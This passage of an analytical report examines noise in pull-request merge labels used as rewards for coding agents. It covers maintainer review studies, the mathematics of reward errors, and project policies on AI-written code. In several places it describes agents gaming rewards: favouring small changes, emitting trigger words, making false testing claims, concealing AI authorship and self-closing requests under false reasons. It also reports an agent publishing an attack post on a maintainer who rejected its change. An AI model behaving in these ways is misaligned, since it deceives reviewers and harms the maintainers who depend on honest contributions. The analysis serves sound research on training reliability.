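Maintainers refused some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. They refused others because the patch broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue, so part of the gap comes from bugs that the tests missed. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic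 models.

The comparison with human patches is unequal because each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work during review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study also covers only one benchmark and no model released after 2025.

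The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, the difference between their gaps could come from the projects or from the two maintainers.

### What the 68% measures

The 68% comes from comparing original merge decisions with new ones made under different conditions, so it doesn't measure how often two reviewers in the same position agree. The reviewer may have been a different person, the project's standards may have changed since the issue was open, and the new review took place in an artificial setting. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, so no two people in the study reviewed the same patch.

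The study's setting probably lowered the acceptance rate. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated tests, although METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which may have encouraged them to look for faults. Requesting changes had no consequences, because no contributor was waiting for an answer.

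In a real project, a request for changes often leads to a revision and then a merge. The 68% is the acceptance rate for one version in one review, whereas a merge label records the outcome after any revisions. Many of the rejected golden patches seem to have been close to acceptable, so the share of good changes that go unmerged by chance could be well below 32%.

Other features of the study may have raised the rate. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which are a common reason to request changes. Some maintainers may also have recognised code that is now part of their own project.

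The sample is also small, at 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A baseline of 54% would reduce the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and a baseline of 80% would increase it to about 29.

A 68% acceptance rate, even if exact, could arise in two ways. Each golden patch might have a 68% chance of acceptance every time someone reviews it. Or 68% of the patches might satisfy every current maintainer while the other 32% satisfy none, perhaps because standards have risen. A second independent review of each patch would distinguish these cases, because the two maintainers would agree on $0.68^2 + 0.32^2$, or 56%, of the patches in the first case and on all of them in the second.

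### How often code reviewers disagree

Some projects record each reviewer's opinion. OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, have reviewers score each change from −2 to +2. Only core members can give a +2, which approves the change, or a −2, which blocks it.

*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) studied 49,694 reviews from two OpenStack projects and two Qt projects. It counted a change as divisive if the same version received both a positive and a negative score. The table gives the share of divisive changes among those with several reviewers, and how often a project merged a change that one core member approved and another blocked.

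| Project | Divisive changes | Merged if the approval came first | Merged if the block came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova (OpenStack) | 32% | 46% | 94% |
| Neutron (OpenStack) | 37% | 58% | 92% |
| QtBase (Qt) | 19% | 56% | 82% |
| Qt Creator (Qt) | 15% | 43% | 75% |

There may be a good reason for the large effect of order. A core member who approves a change after a colleague has blocked it has probably seen the objection and considers it settled. The last column also covers few changes, from 52 in Nova down to four in Qt Creator.

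One case from QtBase shows how a disagreement between reviewers can determine the label. The first reviewer approved a change, and the second blocked it because they wanted it to cover more. They argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the author, who had contributed several times before, abandoned the change and never submitted another to the project. If the second reviewer had been away that week, the project might well have merged the change.

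These percentages are imperfect measures of independent disagreement. Reviewers can see earlier scores, so some may defer to a colleague, while others may join the review because a change is controversial. A change with five reviewers also has more chances to receive opposing scores than one with two. And reviewers who give the same score may have missed the same fault.

An earlier study by Hirao, Ihara and colleagues, *The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement among Reviewers*, compared outcomes with vote counts. The outcome went against the majority vote for 15% of changes in Qt and 31% in OpenStack. The counts look rough, however, because they include 4,243 OpenStack changes merged with one negative vote and no positive ones, although the project normally requires two approvals. More experienced reviewers agreed with the final outcome more often, perhaps because their opinions had more influence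 on it.

In the Qt projects, 67% of changes in QtBase and 84% in Qt Creator had only one reviewer, so the labels for those changes record one person's judgement. Open disagreement seems to be a fairly rare reason for a change to fail. *On Wasted Contributions* (2021), a study of why contributors abandon pull requests, attributes 4.5% of cases to maintainers who could not agree on how to proceed.

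Raters agree much more when the question is narrow. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether to accept each of 150 automated checks, each meant to enforce one of a project's written rules. They agreed on 94% of verdicts. Their chance-adjusted agreement was 0.72, compared with 0.154 on the same scale for the two raters in Dautovi and Wu. Neither study measured merge decisions, but a merge decision combines many questions, several of them open-ended, so agreement on it is likely to be closer to the lower figure.

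### Random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a project would merge a change with probability $q$ if it always judged correctly, so $q$ is the chance that the change is good. Let $a$ be the false positive rate, the chance that the project merges a bad change, and $b$ the false negative rate, the chance that it refuses a good one. A merge can happen in two ways:

$$P(\text{merge}) = (1-b)\,q + a\,(1-q) = a + (1-a-b)\,q.$$

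The first term covers the good changes that the project accepts, and the second covers the bad changes it accepts. If both error rates equal $e$, the formula reduces to $e + (1-2e)q$, the expression used earlier for chance reversals.

The factor $1-a-b$ determines how much a real improvement in the code raises the reward. If we take METR's 32% at face value as $b$ and assume $a$ is 0.05, the factor is 0.63. Two kinds of change with $q$ of 0.9 and 0.5 would have merge rates of 0.617 and 0.365, so a difference of 0.40 in quality would become a difference of 0.25 in reward.

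The amount of data needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so shrinking the difference to 0.63 of its original size requires about $1/0.63^2 \approx 2.5$ times as much data. The exact multiple depends on the original merge probabilities, because noise also makes nearly certain outcomes less predictable. At the usual significance level and power, telling these two kinds of change apart takes about 17 examples of each with perfect labels and about 58 with noisy ones, or roughly 3.5 times as many.

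The value of $a$ is the weakest part of this calculation, because METR didn't resubmit changes that projects had rejected for being bad and so has no figure for it. The performance fixes discussed in the previous section suggest that $a$ can be much higher than 0.05. Suppose 60% of the merged fixes work and 20% of the rejected ones do. With the 57% merge rate from the study of those fixes, $a$ would be 0.40 and $b$ would be 0.20. The factor would fall to 0.40, and training would need about six times the data. If 60% of the fixes in each group worked, the factor would be zero and the label would carry no information about whether a fix works.

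In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how such errors affect reinforcement learning when training compares each attempt with the average of its group. Subtracting the average removes $a$, because $a$ raises every attempt's expected reward equally. This leaves the gap between good and bad attempts, $(1-b)-a$, which is the same factor as before and which they call $J$. In their model, training improves the agent if $J$ is positive, leaves it drifting if $J$ is zero, and makes it worse if $J$ is negative. Their experiments with artificial errors on Python tasks matched these predictions.

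The model also predicts that, with any positive $J$ and unlimited training, the agent does as well as it would with perfect labels. But false negatives make late improvement much slower. Without them, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, so reaching 0.1% takes about three times as much training as reaching 1%. With false negatives, the rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, so reaching 0.1% takes ten times as much training as reaching 1%.

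Real training runs stop before that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, reports that one of Rad and colleagues' runs with perfect rewards ended with a score of 20.8. With $J$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. In another experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

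Almost all of this evidence comes from maths problems and short programs. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents on long tasks while measuring the effect of reward errors, so applying these results to merge labels is an extrapolation.

### Errors that an agent can learn to exploit

All of the reasoning above assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every change of a given quality. Errors are then random, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the change is good. With systematic errors, that chance also depends on something else, such as the change's length or its author's name.

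Suppose reviewers check small changes less carefully and put off large ones. The error rates in this example are invented.

| Attempt | $q$ | $a$ | $b$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Small change of the same quality | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Small change of lower quality | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

An agent that switches from large changes to equally good small ones raises its reward from 0.40 to 0.69 without improving its code. If the small changes are worse, the reward still rises to 0.55 while the chance that a change is good falls by 20 percentage points. The label is informative within each size, with $J$ at 0.50 for large changes and 0.70 for small ones, but more data would only reinforce the preference for small changes.

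Errors that depend on the project have a different effect. Suppose a strict project has the rates used earlier ($a = 0.05$, $b = 0.32$) and a permissive one merges 85% of bad changes and 95% of good ones. When an agent makes several attempts at one task, they all go to the same project. The strict project still clearly rewards better code, and the permissive one rewards it only slightly, with a $J$ of 0.10, so neither teaches the agent to prefer bad code.

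This becomes a problem when training compares changes across projects. A bad change in the permissive project has a higher expected reward (0.85) than a good change in the strict one (0.68). A filter that keeps merged changes will keep many bad ones from permissive projects, and a reward model trained on the raw labels may score them above good changes from strict projects. Comparing changes across authors causes the same problem. If an agent can choose where to submit or whose account to use, it can also raise its reward through that choice.

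*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, suggests that the error rates depend on who wrote the code. It asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. For all eight types of change, they were less willing when the code was AI-generated. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. These are stated attitudes, but if reviewers act on them, $b$ is higher for openly AI-written code than for the same code under a human name.

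In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how systematic errors affect training. They trained small language models on long sums and added errors to the program that checked the answers. Random errors made training take longer, but it reached a similar result. The same happened when the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

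Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and their accuracy stopped improving early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models began writing imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The outcomes differed because answers that began with "Certainly" usually still contained sound arithmetic, whereas the "python" answers didn't.

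The overall error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In one pair of runs, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Accepting only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, produced fewer errors at first than accepting both, but a worse final result, because it pushed the models consistently in one direction. So a low average error rate is not enough for merge labels. A rare mistake could matter more than a common one if the agent can learn to cause it, for example with a confident but false claim about testing.

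Reviewers' standards can also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed agent pull requests and found that they approved more of them as time went on. Among people who had reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, although it fell for Cursor in a very small sample. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, but the agents may all have improved over the same period, or developers may have learned which tasks to give them.

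If approval rose by 9 points for good and bad changes alike, $a$ would rise from 0.05 to 0.14 and $b$ would fall from 0.32 to 0.23, leaving $J$ at 0.63. Comparisons between attempts made at the same time would be as informative as before, but the agent's merge rate would rise by 9 points with no change in the code it wrote.

### Estimating and correcting the errors

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple correction gives the right reward on average:

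$$\hat r = \frac{y - a}{1-a-b},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a merge and 0 otherwise. With rates of 0.05 and 0.32, a merge earns 1.51 and a refusal earns −0.08. A good change then averages exactly 1 and a bad one exactly 0. When the rates are the same everywhere, this only rescales the rewards, and the noise remains. It becomes useful when the rates differ between projects or types of change and the developer can estimate them separately, though it exaggerates the noise wherever $J$ is close to zero.

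Estimating the rates requires a second opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to recheck maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, then adjusted training for the estimated false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi put the gain over the uncorrected checker at 1.2 to 2.8 points. A project could similarly ask a second maintainer to re-review a random sample of rejected pull requests.

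Occasionally using a more reliable reward can also limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at one training step in ten, the runs that had stopped improving recovered, though more slowly than with correct rewards throughout. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker at every other step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

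Two maintainers of the same project could measure the errors in merge labels by independently reviewing about 200 recent pull requests, half of which had been rejected. They would see the test results but not the author or the outcome. If they agreed on 80% of the requests, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Each could then review some of the same requests again several months later, to show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people and how much from one person's inconsistency.

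But high agreement wouldn't rule out systematic error. Two maintainers who both approve small changes with little scrutiny will agree and make the same mistakes. Detecting this requires measuring quality independently of maintainers, such as with separately written tests, and comparing merge rates among changes that do equally well on that measure.

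## Pull requests closed for reasons other than the code

Many agent pull requests close before anyone judges the code, because another change has already fixed the problem, nobody has time for a review, or the project doesn't accept AI-written code. These pull requests get the same merge label as a broken patch.

### How many rejections concern the code

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues counted such cases in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* They took closed agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars and removed those that only bots had reviewed. Annotators then read 353 rejected and 364 merged requests, with two people on each. They recorded an agentic failure if checks or tests failed, or if a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. They recorded a workflow cause for duplicates, superseded changes, inactivity, test submissions and requests sent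 to the wrong place. If they found no reason in the comments, test results or circumstances of the closure, they marked it as unknown.

Agentic failures accounted for 35.7% of the rejections and workflow causes for 31.2%. The other 33.1% were unexplained. Between 31% and 64% of the negative labels therefore don't concern the code, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were judgements against it. Sampling error adds about 5 percentage points of uncertainty at each end.

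The range differs between agents. The table leaves out Claude Code, which had only eight rejections in the sample.

| Agent | Rejections read | Lowest share not about the code | Highest share not about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 153 | 45% | 76% |
| Codex | 113 | 17% | 52% |
| Copilot | 57 | 30% | 67% |
| Cursor | 22 | 5% | 32% |

Devin accounts for 69 of the 110 workflow closures. Without Devin's pull requests, the overall range would be 21% to 56%, so a developer who trains on a different mix of agents should expect a different share.

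Not all pull requests closed for reasons other than the code are false negatives, because a duplicate can also contain broken code. Nobody has measured what share of these pull requests were acceptable, but if 60% were, between 19% and 39% of the negative labels would be false.

Some positive labels also reflect a reviewer's help. In 15.4% of the merged requests, either the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback or a reviewer added commits before the merge, with 28 cases of each. Copilot and Devin account for 54 of these 56 cases. Reviewers mostly supplied missing tests, changes to the test configuration, or adjustments to fit the project's conventions. In one Copilot request to view_components, a library of interface parts, the reviewer corrected the code and merged it without further work by Copilot, so a reward of 1 would credit the agent for a version it didn't finish.

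### Why studies report different shares

Four other studies of AIDev give quite different pictures. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected requests and classified the 562 that were still online. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 rejected fixes and found 14 reasons. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, compared 109 rejections from each of five agents with 109 from humans. Alam, Mondal and Roy classified 326 fixes in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*

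The table groups their categories as closely as the definitions allow. It omits smaller categories, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Study | Fault in the code or failed checks | Another change replaced it | Inactivity or no completed review | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | 39% | 22% | 19% | 4% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 24% | 25% | 41% | No such category |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 17% | 6% | 17% | 49% |
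| Nakashima and colleagues, agents only | 2% | 9% | 8% | 69% |

Much of the difference comes from how each team classified requests that closed with little or no discussion. Ehsani and colleagues classified a request as abandoned by reviewers if it closed without meaningful human interaction. Nakashima and colleagues would usually have marked the same request as unknown. They looked for reasons in the review discussion and started from an earlier list of categories that had no entry for failed tests. A request that failed its tests and closed without a comment could therefore be among their 69%. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) started from the same list and had to add a category for test failures.

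The two studies of fixes are more comparable. Alam and colleagues sampled from 2,113 rejected fixes. Abujadallah and colleagues left out the 616 from Codex, because they could not reliably identify its contribution, and sampled from the remaining 1,497. The share without a visible reason was 4% in the first study and 49% in the second. Leaving out Codex can't explain the difference, because even if all 13 unexplained closures in the first sample came from the other agents, they would make up only about 6% of those agents' rejections in that sample.

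The difference may be partly due to how thoroughly the readers searched. Alam and colleagues followed links to the original issue to check whether another merged request had resolved it, and found one for 72 of their 326 fixes. The other team found only 18 superseded requests in 306. But readers who search more thoroughly can also assign the wrong reason. A maintainer might have chosen the competing fix because the agent's version was worse, in which case the closure was partly a judgement of the code. The raters in the second study initially disagreed about 93 of the 306 requests, so the reason was often unclear even to people reading the same thread.

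Of the pull requests that Nakashima and colleagues read, 62.4% of the human ones and 69.0% of the agent ones were closed without feedback. Training on human pull requests therefore wouldn't avoid the problem.

### How usable code goes unmerged

Two people, or two agents, may solve the same problem independently. Alam and colleagues describe an agent's fix for a data-conversion error in Orleans, a framework for distributed programs. The project merged a broader improvement that resolved the issue, and the agent's pull request was closed. Its label is zero because the other solution was merged, which is little evidence of whether the agent's fix would have worked.

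A superseded request may have contributed code to the project. At PyGraphistry, a library for visualising networks, a maintainer closed an agent's request because a newer one combined several related changes. Ehsani and colleagues classify the closed request as a duplicate. If the newer request included the agent's edits, the project accepted the code but recorded the agent's request as unmerged.

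Priorities can also change after the agent starts work. In another case from Alam and colleagues, an agent fixed a fault in how a program saved its data, but later changes to the surrounding code made the fix unnecessary. The same patch might have received a label of 1 a month earlier. Low-priority or obsolete issues account for 8% of the study's sample.

Sometimes the reviewer stops responding. One agent proposed removing duplicate and unsuitable names from a configuration file and received initial feedback, but never got a final decision. The sample also includes 15 fixes that nobody reviewed, although the agent had asked for a review. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), a study of stalled requests, attributes 14.93% of cases to an unresponsive reviewer and 15.40% to an unresponsive author. In another 17.80%, the author and reviewer had no conversation. Explicit rejection accounts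 for 0.13%.

Reviewers often have too much to read. One maintainer quoted by Ehsani and colleagues said an agent's pull request contained too much material and asked for smaller ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study of forum discussions in which developers say low-quality AI contributions move work from the contributor to the reviewer. Rejecting a pull request also takes time. Abujadallah and colleagues found a median of 1 to 4.5 comments on rejected fixes, depending on the reason for rejection, compared with 2 on merged ones.

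Suppose a project can review 20 pull requests a week and receives 25. If it picks them at random, each has an 80% chance of being reviewed. When agents increase the weekly total to 50, that chance falls to 40%. A type of change that passes review 90% of the time now has a merge rate of 36% instead of 72%, although the code is no worse. Each new pull request lowers the expected reward for all the others, so an agent that submits a large number of them degrades the labels it learns from.

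Automatic closure turns a delay into a negative label. Devin can close its own inactive pull requests, and in one case it commented that there had been no activity for more than seven days. Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity, compared with 2.8% for human pull requests. If Devin's developers extended the limit to 30 days, some of those requests might be merged instead, with no improvement in the code.

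Finally, the person who started the work may abandon it. One developer opened a request only to see how Copilot would handle the task, then closed it. Others give up when the agent stops working. Of the 306 fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues read, 26 failed because the agent crashed, became unreachable or reached a usage limit. Some of these requests contained no code. Developers can also mark a request as a draft to show it isn't ready for review. In *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems*, drafts had 13.81 times the odds of closing without a merge. Including drafts in a dataset therefore means labeling unfinished work as rejected.

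### Projects that refuse AI-written contributions

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python plotting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave agents working with little supervision. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request and describes the decision as routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. A surge of poor AI-assisted contributions was straining the project's reviewers, so it had begun requiring a human who could demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, and later apologised.

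The project's second reason to refuse was that it had set the issue aside for new programmers. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and he spent more time describing and measuring it than he would have needed to write the change. The issue was meant to teach someone how to contribute and perhaps gain the project a regular contributor, which an agent's patch could not do, however well it worked.

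The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the particular machine and wasn't worth merging anyway. So the negative label matched their eventual view of the change, though they hadn't reached it when Shambaugh closed the request. Someone classifying the closure from his first explanation would attribute it to the rule and discard a label that turned out to be right.

Other projects have similar rules, with important differences:

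- NumPy's *AI Policy* prohibits agents from submitting pull requests autonomously, but a person may check AI-generated code and submit it.
- silx's *Policy on generative AI*, for a library used with X-ray data, requires disclosure and prohibits AI on issues marked as easy, because people are meant to learn from them.
- The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* prohibits contributions by agents in the repositories of this organisation, which teaches computing skills to researchers.
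- SunPy's *AI Usage* asks people not to send fully automated requests to this solar physics project, though it accepts responsible use of AI tools.
- Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* allow AI assistance and let maintainers close unproductive requests whatever tool the contributor used.

Under NumPy's rule, the same patch is eligible if a person checks and submits it but ineligible if an agent submits it alone, so the label depends on how someone deployed the agent. If openly AI-written pull requests earn 0 and disguised ones sometimes earn 1, training on these labels also rewards an agent for hiding that it wrote the code. Developers can reduce this incentive by excluding pull requests closed under such rules from the negative examples, but they would also have to remove merges that the agent obtained by concealing its authorship.

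In the data so far, maintainers rarely cited licensing problems or distrust of AI-generated code when rejecting agents' pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues found one rejection for lack of confidence in AI-generated code among 545 agent requests. Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 requests and found four that failed over licensing, for instance because nobody had signed the project's contributor agreement. But both samples come from AIDev's earlier data, before OpenClaw's release, and requests closed without explanation may include more such refusals.

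### Whether an unwanted change is the agent's mistake

People who treat the maintainer's decision as the standard can reply that many of these closures are real failures. A competent contributor looks for existing work, reads the project's rules and asks whether anyone wants the change before writing it. An agent that skips these steps wastes a reviewer's time even if its code is perfect. Ehsani and colleagues interpret their results partly as evidence that agents have difficulty choosing tasks and coordinating with a project. On this view, correcting the label would remove training signal that the agent needs.

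The argument is convincing when the agent chose the task and could have known better, as when MJ Rathbun picked an issue marked for beginners in a project with a rule about human involvement. The argument is much weaker when a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, because the maintainer chose the task. It fails for a duplicate if the competing pull request appeared after the agent had submitted its own.

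Many closures can't be explained by poor judgement, even if every duplicate, unwanted feature, wrong branch and licensing problem counts as poor judgement. Those categories account for 172 of the 562 rejections (31%) in the study by Ehsani and colleagues. Another 228 (41%) had no meaningful human interaction. An agent might avoid some of those 228 by submitting fewer requests, but the closure doesn't indicate which ones to withhold.

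A developer can train an agent not to duplicate work in an open pull request by scoring its decision to submit separately from its code. GitHub records when each pull request opened, so a training system could penalise the decision if a competing request was already visible and leave it unscored otherwise. The penalty should apply to the agent's choice of task, because a single zero for the whole attempt would also make the agent less likely to write that code again, even in a project that needs it.

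### Dropping, relabelling or explaining the closures

The simplest remedy is to discard unexplained closures. Peralta and colleagues recommend excluding them or treating them separately when evaluating agents. Nakashima and colleagues tested rules for finding them automatically. One rule removes requests that their own authors closed within seven days. Another removes requests closed within 45 days without a comment from the person who closed them. The second rule's classifications were right 73.0% of the time, averaged over explained and unexplained closures, so it also discards some closures with a stated reason.

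Dropping these cases introduces a bias if maintainers are more likely to close bad code without comment. They may not think the problems in an obviously poor patch are worth explaining. The seven-day rule can also discard informed judgements of the code, such as when a developer launches an agent, dislikes the result and closes the request the same day. Removing these negative labels makes the agent look better than it is.

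The choice of which closures to exclude can change a comparison between agents. In the requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, the merge rate was 71% for Codex and 54% for Devin. If the sampled reasons are representative, excluding only the workflow closures raises the rates to 75% and 68%. Excluding the unexplained closures as well raises them to 84% and 83%, which nearly eliminates Devin's disadvantage. A developer who used the raw labels to decide which agent's work to imitate might be selecting mainly for how people use Codex.

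A less drastic option is to keep unexplained closures as unlabelled examples. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on known positives and an unsorted mixture of positives and negatives. Here, merged requests would be the positives and unexplained closures would be the mixture. The method uses an estimate of the share of good changes in the mixture to work out how the model classifies the bad ones.

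Suppose a reward model gives high scores to 80% of merged changes and to 50 of 100 changes closed without explanation. If 40 of those 100 are good and resemble the merged ones, about 32 of them should receive high scores. The other 18 high scores must belong to the 60 bad changes, so the model overrates 30% of them. Training can then reduce that percentage without labels showing which closed changes are bad. If only 20 of the 100 were good, the figure would be 34 out of 80, or 43%.

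The result depends on an estimate of the share of unexplained closures that were good changes. It also depends on merged changes resembling the good unmerged ones, which they may not, because merges also depend on the author and the project. Defective merges add another error because the method assumes that every merged change is good. Blind reviews of a random sample of unexplained closures would provide an estimate of the share and show whether the good ones differ from merged changes.

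The third remedy is to classify the reason for closing from the discussion and keep the negative label only when the objection concerns the code. A language model can do this cheaply, but only if there is a written discussion to classify. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study that used such a classifier and found that most rejected requests had no comments on specific lines. Among those with such comments, functional faults in the code were the most common reason for rejection. Keeping only explained rejections would therefore overrepresent the faults that reviewers are more likely to describe.

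The subject of a comment is also a poor guide to the outcome. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compared comments on 483 rejected and 2,035 accepted pull requests. Functionality was the main concern in both groups, and testing accounted for 6.53% of comments on rejected requests and 5.44% on accepted ones. A classifier would have to identify both what each objection was about and whether the agent resolved it.

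If a closure marked "superseded" or "inactive" carries no penalty, an agent that expects a rejection could learn to close its own request and give one of those reasons. The system should therefore check the stated reason against events outside the agent's control, such as the merge of a competing request.

When a competing pull request exists, the developer can also run that request's tests on the agent's version. The results could provide direct evidence in place of the missing judgement for many of the 22% of rejected fixes whose problem another change resolved. A working patch may fail tests written for a different solution, but unlike the merge label, the results would distinguish a broken duplicate from a good patch that arrived second.

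## Project conventions and general code quality

A maintainer may reject a change for code problems that would matter in almost any codebase, such as a 400-line function or a silently ignored error. Other objections depend on one project's conventions, such as how it names things, where it keeps its tests or whether each pull request must do only one job. Maintainers in METR's study gave both kinds of reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests.

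A 400-line function looks the same in any project, so a model can learn to avoid it from labels pooled across thousands of projects. But a model needs information about the project as well as the change to detect when the change breaks that project's conventions.

### Static-analysis warnings

In *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019), Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues ran PMD, a static-analysis tool, on 36,344 pull requests to 28 Java projects. They counted the warnings each request introduced under PMD's default rules, 4.7 million in total from 253 rules. For each project, they trained eight types of classifier to predict acceptance from those counts. The average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing. They concluded that the quality of the submitted code does not influence acceptance.

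That is too strong, even on their own counts. The acceptance rates below come from their totals.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one warning | 10,563 | 11,228 | 48% |
| No warnings | 8,558 | 5,528 | 61% |

Lenarduzzi and colleagues reported a chi-squared result of 0.12 for this table and concluded that warnings and acceptance are unrelated. But 0.12 is the table's phi coefficient, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1. The chi-squared statistic is about 518, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual level. *Code smells in pull requests*, by Azeem, Shafiq and colleagues, found a gap in the same direction. In about 21,000 requests to 25 Java projects, code smells (signs of poor design such as overlong methods) appeared in 37% of accepted requests and 44% of rejected ones.

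The warnings may still explain little of the 13-point gap in the table. Acceptance ranged from 8% at Spring Boot to 92% at guacamole-client, so the gap would appear if stricter projects received code with more warnings. Larger pull requests also have more warnings. The near-random AUC within single projects suggests that differences between projects explain much of the gap.

PMD warnings are a weak measure of quality. Four rules produced 61% of them. Two of these flag values that never change but aren't marked "final", one flags missing comments, and one flags code that reaches through one object to use another. A good Java project can ignore all four, and PMD's documentation recommends that users choose their own rules. The warnings also don't show whether a bug fix works.

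Some of the labels may also be wrong. Spring Boot, Spring Framework, Netty and Hibernate had acceptance rates between 8% and 16% and accounted for 59% of all rejections. Rates that low can mean that maintainers merge by hand, as they do at curl. Lenarduzzi and colleagues counted closures by a commit as acceptances but acknowledge that they may have missed other manual merges. Labelling merged pull requests as rejected would pull the AUC towards 0.5 even if maintainers cared about the warnings.

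### Code that looks unlike the rest of the project

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, compared changes with the project's own code instead of a universal list of rules. They used a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word or symbol (a token) is, given the ones before it. The usual measure of how unusual a piece of code looks to such a model is its cross-entropy:

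$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each one. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit to the sum, and one with a probability of 1/32 adds 5. Suppose a project always checks for empty values with the pattern `if not x:`. A model of its code might give `if not config:` an average of 1 bit per token and `if len(config) == 0:` an average of 2. Both lines fix the configuration crash, but the second is less like the rest of the project's code.

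Hellendoorn and colleagues found that rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's code than accepted ones. Less similar changes were more likely to get a thorough review, and contributors wrote more conforming code as they gained experience. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (2021) reports the same pattern for OpenStack, where accepted patches were more predictable than abandoned ones. However, that study modelled the patches themselves, so it measured how much a patch resembled other submissions.

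Reviewers may reject unusual code for reasons other than style. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) investigated whether code that a language model finds improbable is more likely to contain bugs. If it is, reviewers may reject unusual changes because they are broken. Newcomers' code also conforms less, and maintainers may reject it because they have less reason to trust newcomers. If the measured version of a change includes corrections made during review, accepted changes may look more typical because reviewers asked for those corrections.

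In *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of code style from that of the contributor's experience. They studied 50,092 closed pull requests to 117 Java projects and first corrected the merge labels. Of the 11,923 requests that GitHub showed as unmerged, 2,921 had in fact been merged.

One study checked every file modified in a pull request against 37 style rules, before and after the change. A pull request counted as inconsistent on a rule if at least one file went from obeying it to breaking it, or the reverse. Half of all pull requests were inconsistent on at most one rule. The study then used a regression to relate the number of inconsistent rules to the pull request's outcome, with a separate baseline for each project and controls for the author's record and the size of the change.

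In a typical project, a pull request with average features had an 88% chance of being merged. An increase of one standard deviation in inconsistency lowered this to 85%, while the same increase in the author's number of previously merged requests raised it to 95% (both features are on a logarithmic scale). Of the individual rules, only those on tabs and line length had even a small effect, and a formatting program can enforce both.

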